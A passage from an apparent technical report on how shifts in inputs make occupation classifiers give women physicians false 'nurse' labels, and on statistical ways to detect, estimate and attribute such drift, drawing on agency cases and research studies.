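Similarity between jobs explains only part of these results. Few people would confuse a DJ's biography with a nurse's, yet the classifier with ordinary training scored 47.1% on that pair, not much better than on chiropractors and nurses. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that their measure does not account for how easily the classifier can detect gender in each job's biographies. The flipped training labels probably matter too, since they make even very different jobs harder to learn.

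Having only two jobs to choose from also makes a classifier unusually likely to follow a misleading gender cue. In a test with six jobs, a classifier given ordinary training was 89.7% accurate on data like the training sets and 70.6% accurate when the gender pattern was reversed, with only a quarter of its answers following the misleading cue. The researchers ran this test once. They chose jobs from several different fields, so it may understate the problem for a classifier whose list contains several medical jobs.

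### What milder shifts do

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, compared a full reversal with a milder change. They fine-tuned six open language models (trained them further on examples of a task), with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to tell attorneys from paralegals. In the training data, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women.

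The test used the same 582 biographies three times, each time with a different gender mix. Another language model changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender where necessary and left the rest of the text alone. Differences between the three results therefore come from the gender cues, not from the work described.

The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a random attorney. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover two ways of fine-tuning.

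| Share of people with the usual gender for their job | Fine-tuned models | Same models without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75–0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.27–0.38 | 0.76 |

In the middle row, gender stopped being informative but did not become misleading, and the fine-tuned models still lost most of their advantage over the models without fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 0.95 on the same balanced test, so most of the loss came from what the other fine-tuned models had learned about gender.

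The gender mix hardly affected the models without fine-tuning, although they were less accurate to begin with. For this pair of jobs, most of the dependence on gender came from the fine-tuning examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model on an unbalanced set of biographies can therefore get excellent test results from a classifier that is much more sensitive to changes in the gender mix.

The strength of the link in the training data matters a lot. When Matton and colleagues weakened it from 95% to 75% and reversed that weaker pattern in the test, the fine-tuned models still scored 0.84 to 0.88.

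That milder condition is probably the better guide to physicians and nurses. In the Bias in Bios counts, replacing "he" with "she" multiplies the odds of "nurse" against "physician" by about 10. The same factor for "paralegal" against "attorney" is 9 in the 75% training data (3 × 3) and 361 in the 95% data (19 × 19). The performance of an ordinary classifier of physicians and nurses should therefore fall much less than the most extreme results suggest. The comparison is rough, because the jobs differ and the gender mix would seldom reverse in practice.

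The closest equivalent to a false "nurse" label in this study is a woman attorney labelled "paralegal". The ranking score does not count such errors, because their number depends on the minimum score the system requires to assign the label.

### When scrubbing stops working

The software that prepares the texts can also cause a wording shift. Suppose the directory's operator deletes names, pronouns and titles before classification, and an update breaks that step. The classifier then starts receiving texts containing "he" and "she", even though the biographies themselves haven't changed.

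A neural network can respond to words that were missing from its training texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one on scrubbed biographies and then gave it unscrubbed ones. It put much more attention on "she" than the version trained with that word did. A bag-of-words classifier would ignore the word, because it learns no weight for words missing from its training texts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to word embeddings. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings, so the network can treat "she" much like the gendered words that scrubbing left in place, such as "women" and "husband". They add that "she" seems to be a stronger signal of gender than anything in the network's training data.

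A high attention weight on "she" does not prove that the word changed any labels, because later calculations in the network can cancel or outweigh its contribution. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with another common measure of a word's importance, and that very different sets of weights could lead to the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the effect of altering attention weights in trained text classifiers. Words with more attention tended to matter more to the predictions, but the relationship was too noisy to rely on.

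A direct test would be to give the network trained on scrubbed text two copies of each biography, one with "he" and one with "she", and count how many labels differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues report their pronoun swap only for classifiers trained on full text, so it is unknown how many labels would change if the scrubbing step failed.

If it did change them, the total number of "nurse" labels might not show it, because "he" makes the classifier less likely to label a man "nurse" and "she" makes it more likely to label a woman "nurse". Suppose that, with scrubbing working, the classifier labels 5% of the directory's physicians "nurse" whatever their gender, which is 40 people, 10 of them women. If scrubbing then fails and the error rates become the baseline 10% for women and 2% for men, the number of physicians wrongly labelled "nurse" falls from 40 to 32, but the number of women among them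 doubles to 20.

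## What happened when official occupation coders met changed inputs?

The clearest case comes from the United States in 2020, when COVID-19 nearly quadrupled the estimated number of registered nurses missing work through injury or illness. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) coded the COVID-19 cases by hand instead of leaving them to the agency's model, so the episode shows how an agency handled a real surge in nurse cases, but not what the model would have done alone. Measured losses of accuracy come from French coders, and a direct test of gendered wording comes from German job titles.

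### The US injury coder before 2020

The BLS coder assigns a code only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and staff code the rest. According to Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the coder assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014, 77% for 2017 and an estimated 91% for 2018.

In Measure's 2017 tests, a neural network got 78.6% of occupation codes right, compared with 68.3% for the manual process. The test cases came from 2011 and the training cases from 2011 to 2015, so the comparison did not test how accurate the network would be on data from a very different year.

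The coder receives the worker's job title, the employer's name and industry, and short answers about the accident, but not the worker's sex. The logistic regression model that BLS used until 2017 did not use the accident answers to choose an occupation. Measure's proposed neural design uses them, and BLS adopted a network of that kind for 2018. Since then, a pronoun in those answers could in principle affect the occupation code, though it may not refer to the worker. In Measure's example of the nurse with the strained back, the only pronoun is "her", and it refers to the patient.

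### A real surge in nurses

Injury and illness cases with at least one day away from work rose by 290.8% among registered nurses in 2020, to 78,740, and by 249.7% among nursing assistants, to 96,480, according to BLS's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2021). Across private industry, such cases rose by only 32.4%. Registered nurses' share of the cases therefore grew from 2.3% to 6.7%, which is a prevalence shift.

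A later BLS article separates out COVID-19 for the health care and social assistance sector, where nearly all of these nurses work:

| Occupation | Cases, 2019 | Cases, 2020 | COVID-19 cases, 2020 | Other cases, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 19,820 | 78,050 | 53,440 | 24,610 |
| Nursing assistants | 27,320 | 95,890 | 65,260 | 30,630 |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 5,270 | 28,870 | 22,680 | 6,190 |

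COVID-19 accounts for 92% of the increase among registered nurses. The industry figures also suggest that the surge was real, because they depend on the employer, not the occupation coder. Cases in nursing and residential care facilities rose from 44,020 to 205,780, and cases in hospitals from 52,140 to 148,360.

Women's share of the cases also rose, from 39% to 50%. More cases in jobs held mostly by women would raise that share even if the gender mix within every job stayed the same, so the rise is not necessarily a composition shift.

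The wording changed at the same time. About two-thirds of the registered nurses' cases now involved a disease that did not exist when BLS collected the earlier training data. The injury classification had no code for it, so BLS used a category for other viral diseases. That category had 20 cases in 2015, the last earlier year for which BLS published a figure, and 390,020 in 2020, according to BLS's *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data*.

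The two changes could have caused opposite errors in a fixed model. The odds that a case concerned a registered nurse had roughly tripled, but the model's weights still reflected the old odds. If nothing else had changed, it would have coded too few workers with unclear job titles as nurses. The new wording could have led it to code too many workers as nurses. For example, a report about a hospital cleaner who caught the virus from a patient might contain many words that the model had mostly seen in nurses' reports. A clear job title such as "cleaner" should usually prevent that mistake. There seems to be no published test of either effect.

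### How BLS handled the new cases

For the 2020 survey, BLS staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and common. BLS then added COVID-19 cases to the training data, and the model assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021–22.

That 92% is the share of codes the model was confident enough to assign, not the share it got right. Retraining may not explain all of the rise from about 85% for 2019, because BLS also switched to a transformer for 2021 and began collecting details of workers who had only changed duties or moved to another job because of an injury. The share fell to 81% for 2023, when BLS adopted a new list of injury codes and could not convert all its old training data cleanly.

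Hand-coding by keyword was a sensible response to this shift because most of the unfamiliar cases probably contained one of the two words. It would not help with a rise in the number of women physicians, because their reports would not necessarily contain any new words. In slides from the year before the pandemic, Measure recommended a broader precaution against unexpected changes, which was to keep people involved and regularly check a sample of cases.

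The published counts are weak evidence of the model's own behaviour. They are estimates for all of private industry, based on a sample of employers, and people probably assigned most of the registered-nurse codes for 2020. There also appears to be no published breakdown of the coder's errors by gender, though BLS should have the data to produce one, since it publishes separate case counts for women and men.

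### How much accuracy French coders lost

France's statistics office, Insee, uses a classifier to assign an activity code to each newly registered company. The classifier was 89% accurate on historical data but only 80% accurate on newer descriptions that staff had coded by hand, according to Insee's *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model* (2024). Insee attributes the drop to a distribution shift, as new kinds of business appear and existing ones change what they do.

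This classifier codes industries, not jobs, so its errors provide no evidence about gender. Some of the nine-point drop may also come from the labels. Insee considers its older labels less reliable, and only one person coded each of the newer descriptions.

Insee's census work is closer to the nurse case because it concerns occupations. Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census*, report that a model trained on one year's answers lost 4 percentage points of accuracy four years later. Accuracy fell more when the source changed. A later model coded about 67% of employees' occupations correctly from census answers, but only around 50% from labour force survey answers. Most people in that survey pick their job from a list, so the answers left for a model to code may be unusually difficult.

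Other occupation coders have lost far more accuracy. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 46% to 79% for existing tools on data like their training data. Three tools tested on outside datasets scored 17%, 20% and 26%. The researchers' own system looks up official occupation descriptions and has a language model choose between them, so it needs no hand-coded training examples. It scored 42.6% on 36,062 job descriptions from a study in Asia in which human coders agreed with one another 51% to 56% of the time.

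None of these figures shows whether the extra errors fell more on women or on men. That depends partly on the coder's inputs. France's older census coder, a set of hand-written rules, used the person's sex as an input for every type of occupation, according to Insee's *Professions salariée (PROFS), non salariée (PROFI) et antérieure (PROFA)* (2017). One of its job grades is called "instituteur, infirmière", which uses the masculine word for schoolteacher and the feminine word for nurse.

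Leroy and colleagues left sex out of the new coder's inputs. They used only the job description and a few facts about the employment, partly to avoid bias from correlations they had not foreseen. But a French job title can still reveal a person's gender, since a male nurse is an "infirmier" and a female nurse is an "infirmière". The new coder splits words into short runs of letters, so it can learn a separate weight for the feminine ending.

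### Masculine and feminine job titles

In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) tested whether such endings change the codes suggested for German job titles. They took 39 pairs of titles, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (male and female author), from a 2019 telephone survey. Professional coders had already assigned each answer one of 1,286 official codes.

The researchers used five embedding models. For each title, they retrieved the five official occupations with the most similar embeddings. They repeated this with seven versions of the official text, made up of different combinations of descriptions, tasks and example titles.

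Depending on the model and the version, 54% to 82% of the pairs received different sets of five suggestions. The suggestions for "Autor" included composer and publishing manager, while those for "Autorin" included editor and notary, but both forms of "author" had the same first suggestion. A pair counts as different even if only one of the five suggestions changes, so these percentages are not error rates.

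A more useful measure is how often the correct code appears among the five. An OpenAI model had the largest gap, including the correct code for 72% of the feminine titles and 54% of the masculine ones. With 39 pairs, that 18-point gap is a difference of only seven titles. An IBM model was mostly balanced but favoured masculine titles by 15 points with one version of the official text. The other three models had gaps below 10 points that changed direction between versions, which Kononykhina and colleagues say may be noise.

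Even the 18-point gap is somewhat uncertain, because it is the largest of 35 comparisons. The masculine and feminine titles also came from different respondents, so the correct code may not have been the same for both. The study is good evidence that a gendered ending changes a model's suggestions, but weak evidence about which gender gets worse suggestions. It also tested the embedding models directly, not a coder that an agency uses.

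Job matching has a similar problem. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025), García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues had five models rank thousands of jobs by similarity to a title in German, Spanish, French or Portuguese. They compared the rankings for the masculine and feminine forms using a score that gives most weight to the top of the list. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.5 means one is the reverse of the other. Average scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95.

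In one model, the most affected Spanish title was "lawyer". Eight of the top 20 results for the feminine form, "abogada", were junior positions such as assistant or intern, compared with two for the masculine "abogado". The researchers picked this pair because it had the lowest score, so it is not typical. The mistake resembles labelling a woman physician "nurse", since the feminine form led to lower-ranked jobs.

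### If a form starts collecting feminine titles

German forms have traditionally used masculine titles for everyone. Suppose a hospital register records all its ward physicians as "Stationsarzt", and a new form lets women enter "Stationsärztin". This is a pure wording shift that affects only women, since the people and their jobs stay the same.

In this invented example, the coder receives only the job title. It codes "Stationsarzt" correctly but places "Stationsärztin" closest to "Stationsschwester", a traditional title for a female ward nurse. If 200 women use the new title, the register gains 200 false nurse labels as soon as the form changes, all of them for women. The increase would be more gradual if women adopted the new titles over several years. A coder that also receives a description of the person's duties would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

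The change could also improve the labels. If the coder recognises the feminine title for a nurse more reliably than the masculine one, some women nurses it used to miss will now get the right code. The total number of "nurse" labels would rise in either case. Before changing the form, an agency can run the masculine and feminine versions of each title through the coder to find out which titles will cause problems.

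### Is there a published incident?

No known published report describes a deployed occupation classifier assigning a gendered job label more often because its inputs changed. The US surge involved real nurses, the French studies did not break down errors by gender, and the German study was an experiment.

In the closest documented incident, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) miscoded UK survey answers after adopting a new list of occupations. The cause was a change to the system rather than drift, as the new system mishandled extra details in people's answers, such as whether an accountant was "qualified". ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data in Office for National Statistics* (2022) concludes that there should be no overall bias, because workers in the most affected occupations closely matched the whole workforce by age, sex, ethnicity and location.

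That comparison would miss some gendered errors. If the system had miscoded women accountants more often than men in the same job, the share of women in the affected occupations could still have matched the workforce. The error also took a long time to correct. It affected data from January 2021, ONS announced it in July 2022, and ONS (2023) scheduled the revised data for July 2023 after postponing the release twice.

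The lack of a published incident is only weak evidence that such drift is rare. To notice it, an agency would have to compare a coder's labels with people's true jobs repeatedly over time, separately for women and men. None of the agencies described here has published a series of such comparisons.

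## How can the drift be detected when few true labels are known?

Without true labels, an operator can tell that the biographies or the classifier's outputs have changed, but not whether the extra "nurse" labels are wrong. To find that out, the operator needs a sample of biographies coded by hand. A small sample is enough to reveal a large jump in errors, but detecting a small rise takes thousands of biographies.

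### What the outputs and texts can reveal

The simplest thing to watch is the share of people labelled "nurse". A chi-squared test checks whether that share has changed by more than chance would explain. With two labels, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table shows the test results for each changed version of the invented staff directory, compared with the original.

| Change to the directory | Share labelled "nurse" | False nurse labels | Chi-squared statistic |
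|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 32 | – |
| Composition shift | 24.3% | 56 | 1.6 |
| Wording shift | 28.3% | 96 | 10.9 |
| Prevalence shift | 33.8% | 32 | 38.2 |

The harmless prevalence shift produces by far the strongest alarm, while the composition shift produces none, even though it increases the false labels by 75%. In a directory ten times as large, the composition shift would also be statistically significant, but the harmless shift would still produce the strongest alarm.

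Most classifiers also give a confidence for each label, and average confidence may fall when texts become harder to classify. But a label can become wrong with little change in confidence. In the earlier example of a template that adds a phrase about patient care, a woman physician's label changes from "physician" at 60% confidence to "nurse" at 58%. A male physician keeps the correct label, but its confidence falls further, from 94% to 88%.

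Some monitors use a second model trained to predict where the first one makes mistakes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes several recent attempts to separate harmful from harmless shifts without labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such monitors depend on assumptions about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Those assumptions are hard to check without true labels, and they are least reliable just after the inputs change.

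A third option is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Texts vary in too many ways to compare directly, so the operator first has to summarise them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of summarising data, using images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The best results came from testing the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task.

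For an occupation classifier, that means comparing the old and new probabilities for each of the 28 jobs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because each of the 28 tests could raise a false alarm, the cut-off for each one falls from 0.05 to 0.05 / 28, or about 0.002. The test could detect a gradual rise in the probability of "nurse" for physicians before many labels change. It would miss any change in the texts that leaves the probabilities the same.

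Rabanser and colleagues also trained a "domain classifier" to tell old data from new. If it beats chance on examples it has not seen, the data have changed. It can also pick out the new examples that look least like the old ones. The researchers suggest having people label those examples and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This check needs few labels, but it does not give the model's overall error rate, because the examples are chosen for being unusual.

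None of these signals is enough to show harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, points out that a model's inputs or outputs can drift without any loss of performance.

### Estimating the true share of nurses

If the classifier's error rates have stayed the same, an operator can work out the true share of nurses from the share of "nurse" labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem of estimating the true rate with the example of a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. For months the model finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, and then one week in January the figure rises to 5%.

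Let p be the true share of nurses and q the share of people labelled "nurse". The formula also needs the classifier's TPR for nurses and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of everyone else labelled "nurse". Both come from older data with known jobs. Then:

1. The "nurse" labels come from nurses and non-nurses: q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).
2. Collecting the terms in p gives q − FPR = p × (TPR − FPR).
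3. Therefore p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the original directory, the classifier labels 187 of the 200 nurses and 32 of the 800 physicians "nurse", so the TPR is 93.5% and the FPR is 4%. After the prevalence shift, q is 33.8%, and the formula gives (33.8 − 4) / (93.5 − 4), or 33.3%. This matches the true share of nurses, 400 of 1,200 people.

With 28 jobs, the same reasoning gives 28 equations, one for each label. The rates form a confusion matrix, and solving the equations means inverting it. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, under three conditions:

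- Texts within each job must have the same distribution as before.
- The older labelled data must include every job in the new data. Midwives who join the directory would break this condition if the older data had none.
- The matrix must be invertible. With two jobs, this means that the TPR and FPR must differ. If they are close, the formula divides by a number near zero and greatly magnifies any sampling error.

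Sampling error matters even for a good classifier. With 1,000 people and the directory's rates, the estimate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, and any uncertainty in the rates adds to this.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The composition and wording shifts both break the first condition because they change the distribution of physicians' texts. The FPR rises from 4% to 7% under the composition shift and to 12% under the wording shift. A formula that still uses 4% counts the extra false positives as real nurses.

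| Change to the directory | True share of nurses | Estimate for everyone together | Estimate for women and men separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Composition shift | 20.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Wording shift | 20.0% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| Prevalence shift | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Estimating the number of nurses separately for women and men corrects the error in the composition case. The classifier labels 221 of the 680 women in that directory "nurse", or 32.5%. With the rates for women, the formula gives (32.5 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 26.5%, which is 180 nurses. The same calculation for men gives 20 nurses, so the total is the correct 200. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this approach works without new labels as long as the texts of people with the same job and gender keep the same distribution. The operator must also know each person's gender.

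The wording shift changes those texts, so separate estimates do not help, and here they are slightly worse. Shifts that cancel each other out are a bigger problem. If nurses fall from 20% to about 12% of the directory just as the new template arrives, the estimate stays at 20% and the operator sees no change.

Experiments on real text show the same weakness. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 Amazon reviews. In one test, they trained a classifier on book reviews and applied it to electronics reviews, keeping half of the reviews positive in both. Counting the classifier's labels gave an average error of 7.0 percentage points, and the corrected estimate gave 9.0. But when only a quarter of the electronics reviews were positive, the correction reduced the average error from 19.4 points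 to 16.8.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check on the first condition. The operator reweights the old texts so that each job has its estimated new share, then tests whether they resemble the new texts. A clear mismatch means that the texts within some job have changed and the estimate is unreliable, but the check does not provide a correct estimate. González and colleagues conclude that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift has occurred. To find out whether the new "nurse" labels are right, the operator has to check some of them.

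### Checking a sample by hand

A random sample of everyone would waste effort, because most people in it would be men whom the classifier rarely labels "nurse". A better plan has four steps:

1. Divide the period's biographies by gender and by the classifier's label.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, taking the most from women labelled "nurse".
3. Have people code each person's job from the full biography, including the job title, without seeing the classifier's label.
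4. Weight each group's results by the size of the group.

Each sample must be weighted by the size of the group it came from. Suppose that in a directory 100 times the size of the original, the classifier labels 19,100 women "nurse" and 18,900 "physician". Coders check 400 of the women labelled "nurse" and find 42 physicians, then check 100 of those labelled "physician" and find 95. Pooling the samples without weights gives 42 of 137 women physicians labelled "nurse", or 31%. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives about 2,000 women physicians labelled "nurse" and 18,000 labelled "physician", so the correct rate is 10%.

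The number of people to check depends mainly on how small a rise the operator wants to detect. The usual approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 10% and 13%, n is about 1,770 women physicians in each period. For the jump from 10% to 30% in the wording example, n is only about 60.

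Nobody knows which women are physicians until the coders have finished. In the original directory, 53% of the women are physicians, so a random sample of women would need about 3,360 biographies to include 1,770 physicians. Concentrating the sample on women labelled "nurse" gives the same precision with about 1,600 biographies, because all the false nurse labels are in that group.

A small organisation may not have enough people to check. With 200 women physicians in each period, it could reliably detect a rise in their error rate from 10% only if the new rate were about 20% or more. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) shows how easily readers of an audit can miss this limit. It tested an audit of medical risk models on artificial patient data, comparing error rates across 15 characteristics, such as age and income. For 12 of them, the measured gap was smaller than the smallest gap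 the audit could reliably detect. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but the detectable minimum was 33 points, and the gap was not significant in any of the 16 diseases. The paper recommends publishing that minimum beside each gap so that readers do not conclude that a model is unbiased when the audit had too little data to tell.

### Combining hand-coded and automatic labels

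When only a small sample is hand-coded, a second model can help estimate the classifier's error rate. Zhang and colleagues propose using the second model's labels for most of the data and the hand-coded labels to correct the estimate. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 biographies, and its labels differ from the classifier's on 8% of them. On 500 hand-coded biographies, the two differ on 9%, but the classifier's true error rate is 12%. The language model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3%, or 11%.

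The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is biased, though a poor second model makes it noisier. A language model that also mistakes women physicians for nurses would miss many of the classifier's errors, but comparing its labels with the hand-coded sample would show how many.

Combining true labels with unlabelled examples led to slightly earlier detection in a test on a question-answering language model. The monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with around step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

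These monitors track the average error since deployment, so a long period of good performance can delay an alarm. An operator worried about false nurse labels should also track them separately for women and men, because a change affecting a few women may hardly move the overall error rate.

### Watching for gradual change

Errors may also rise too slowly for any one month to look unusual. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitoring adds up small excesses until they become large enough to raise an alarm. If S_t is the error rate or gap in period t, μ₀ its normal value and κ a small allowance for noise, then the running total is:

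C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + S_t − μ₀ − κ)

The alarm sounds when C_t reaches a chosen level, h. Suppose the classifier normally labels 10% of women physicians "nurse", and the operator sets an allowance of 1 percentage point and an alarm level, h, of 6. If the rate is 12%, 13%, 13% and 14% in four successive months, C_t rises to 1, 3, 5 and 8, and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. Months with a rate below 11% lower C_t, but never below zero.

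With only 200 women physicians a month, however, chance would typically move the rate by about 2 points, so these settings would cause frequent false alarms. The operator has to choose the allowance and alarm level based on the normal variation in past data.

Roy and colleagues used artificial patients and an artificial shift to test CUSUM on a gap in error rates between patients with different kinds of health insurance. They generated three sets of patients for each of 16 diseases, making 48 runs, and checked the gap after every 1,200 patients. Partway through each run, they made the model increasingly likely to miss disease in the disadvantaged group.

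| Alarm level, in multiples of normal variation | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 checks | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 checks | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 checks | 11 |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of patients, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. Data from the latter were noisier before the shift, so the monitor set a higher alarm level and missed more shifts. An alarm level that works for one hospital's staff directory may therefore work badly for another's.

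CUSUM still needs true labels in every period, because calculating a gap in error rates requires knowing who really had the disease, or who is really a nurse.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, avoided the need for true labels by tracking demographic parity, the difference in how often a model gives each group a particular label. The study used real datasets on subjects such as lending and criminal justice, but simulated the drift. It covered 21 combinations of model and dataset, each already given a fairness correction. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought the gap below the chosen limit of 0.1. Seven or eight steps into the simulated shift, it flagged five more. It never flagged the other seven. Narla set the size of each shift in advance, so these counts show how the monitor responds, not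 how often real systems drift.

Monitoring demographic parity would be misleading in the staff directory. At the start, the classifier labels about 50% of women and 5% of men "nurse", a gap of 46 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. After the composition shift, the gap falls to 26 points because most of the additional women are physicians whom the classifier labels correctly. The monitor would record an improvement even though the number of women physicians labelled "nurse" rose from 20 to 50.

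### When gender is not recorded

Many organisations do not record gender, so an auditor may have to infer it from names or pronouns. This can work well on average. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) found that gender inferred from first names matched survey answers for 94% of the public transport customers compared.

However, inferring gender from names is not equally accurate for everyone. Karimi, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* that accuracy can depend on a person's country of origin. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), which checked the method on 4.5 million scientists, reports much worse results for East Asian names written in the Latin alphabet than for Western names. Leaving out uncertain names does not solve the problem, because in the transport study a 90% confidence cut-off would have disproportionately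 excluded women and people of colour.

Mistakes in inferring gender make a gap look smaller, even when they are equally common for women and men. In the original directory, the classifier labels 10% of women physicians and 2% of men physicians as nurses, a gap of 8 points. Suppose the auditor infers the wrong gender for 6% of each. The group inferred to be women then contains 188 women and 36 men, with an error rate of 8.7%. The group inferred to be men contains 564 men and 12 women, with an error rate of 2.2%. The measured gap is therefore 6.5 points.

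More generally, if mistakes about gender are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes among people of the same job and gender:

measured gap = true gap × (share of women among inferred women − share of women among inferred men)

The second factor depends on the gender mix, so a composition shift alone can change the measured gap. In the directory's composition shift, the measured gap grows from 6.5 to 6.9 points, although the true gap is still 8. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier had become less fair.

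The formula's condition is also doubtful for an occupation classifier, because the clues that reveal gender to the auditor can influence the classifier too. If the auditor infers gender from pronouns and leaves out biographies without any, the audit covers only women whose biographies contain "she" or "her". A classifier that treats "she" as evidence for "nurse" will make more mistakes about these women than about those left out, so the audit will overstate the error rate for women as a whole. Similarly, *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that women whose married surnames lead to the wrong inferred race differ politically from other women of their racial group, which biases comparisons between groups.

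An auditor can sometimes avoid assigning a gender to each person. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, 2021) estimates the make-up of whole groups with methods like the prevalence formula above. For the directory, the auditor would estimate the share of women among people labelled "nurse" and among everyone else. In five kinds of test, this approach measured demographic parity better than earlier methods. Measuring error rates would still require true job labels.

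The choice of gender data also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) rejects predicting individuals' gender from their names, partly because it misgenders people and they cannot contest the result. It accepts some group-level measurements if researchers describe them as measuring the gender others would perceive from a name. Perceived gender may be the right quantity for testing whether a classifier responds to gendered names or pronouns, since its only input is the text. To find out how many women receive false nurse labels, the auditor needs people's self-described gender, and could ask those in the hand-coded sample.

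## Which change in the inputs caused the errors?

When the gender mix and the style of the biographies change at the same time, comparing errors before and after shows only their combined effect. To separate the two effects, an auditor has to estimate how many errors each change would have caused alone. This requires true job labels from both periods and assumptions about how gender, job and text depend on one another.

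### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

In the staff directory, the composition and wording shifts together raised false nurse labels from 32 to 168. An auditor who compares the two directories knows only those two of the four figures in the table below.

| False nurse labels | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old gender mix | 32 | 96 |
| New gender mix | 56 | 168 |

Even with all four figures, the number of extra errors attributed to each change depends on which change is counted first. If the gender mix changes first, it adds 24 of the 136 extra errors and the wording then adds 112. If the wording changes first, it adds 64 and the gender mix then adds 72. The order matters because the new template affects women most.

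### Dividing the errors with Shapley values

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the change in error among the distributions that may have changed. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The auditor calculates the error for every combination of old and new distributions, then averages how much changing each distribution adds to the error over all the orders in which they could change.

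| Order | Added by gender mix | Added by wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender mix first | 24 | 112 | 136 |
| Wording first | 72 | 64 | 136 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 48 | 88 | 136 |

The gender mix therefore gets 35% of the rise and the wording 65%. For n distributions, let v(C) be the rise in error when only the distributions in the set C take their new form. The share of distribution d is:

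share(d) = Σ_C [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with d) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C of distributions that leaves out d, and |C| is the number of distributions in C. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the distributions in C change before d. The number of sets doubles with each extra distribution, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many distributions.

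The shares always add up to the total change. A distribution gets a share of zero if it did not change or if its change did not affect the errors. A share can be negative. For example, false nurse labels among the male physicians rise from 12 to 18. The gender mix contributes −12, because there are fewer men, and the wording contributes +18.

The auditor also has to choose between measuring the number of errors and the error rate. Among women physicians, the number of false nurse labels rises from 20 to 150, and the change in gender mix accounts for 60 of the extra 130. But the change in wording accounts for the whole rise in the percentage of women physicians labelled "nurse", from 10% to 30%.

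### Estimating combinations that never existed

No real directory had the new gender mix with the old wording, but the auditor can estimate how many false nurse labels such a directory would have by reweighting the old one. Women physicians rise from 200 to 500, so each woman counts as 2.5 people. Men fall from 600 to 300, so each man counts as half a person. The old directory had 20 women and 12 men with false nurse labels, so the estimate is 20 × 2.5 + 12 × 0.5 = 56 false labels.

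Reweighting for wording is harder, because the auditor needs to know how much more common each text has become among people of the same job and gender. Zhang and colleagues estimate this by training models to tell old data from new. The weight is a ratio of two odds:

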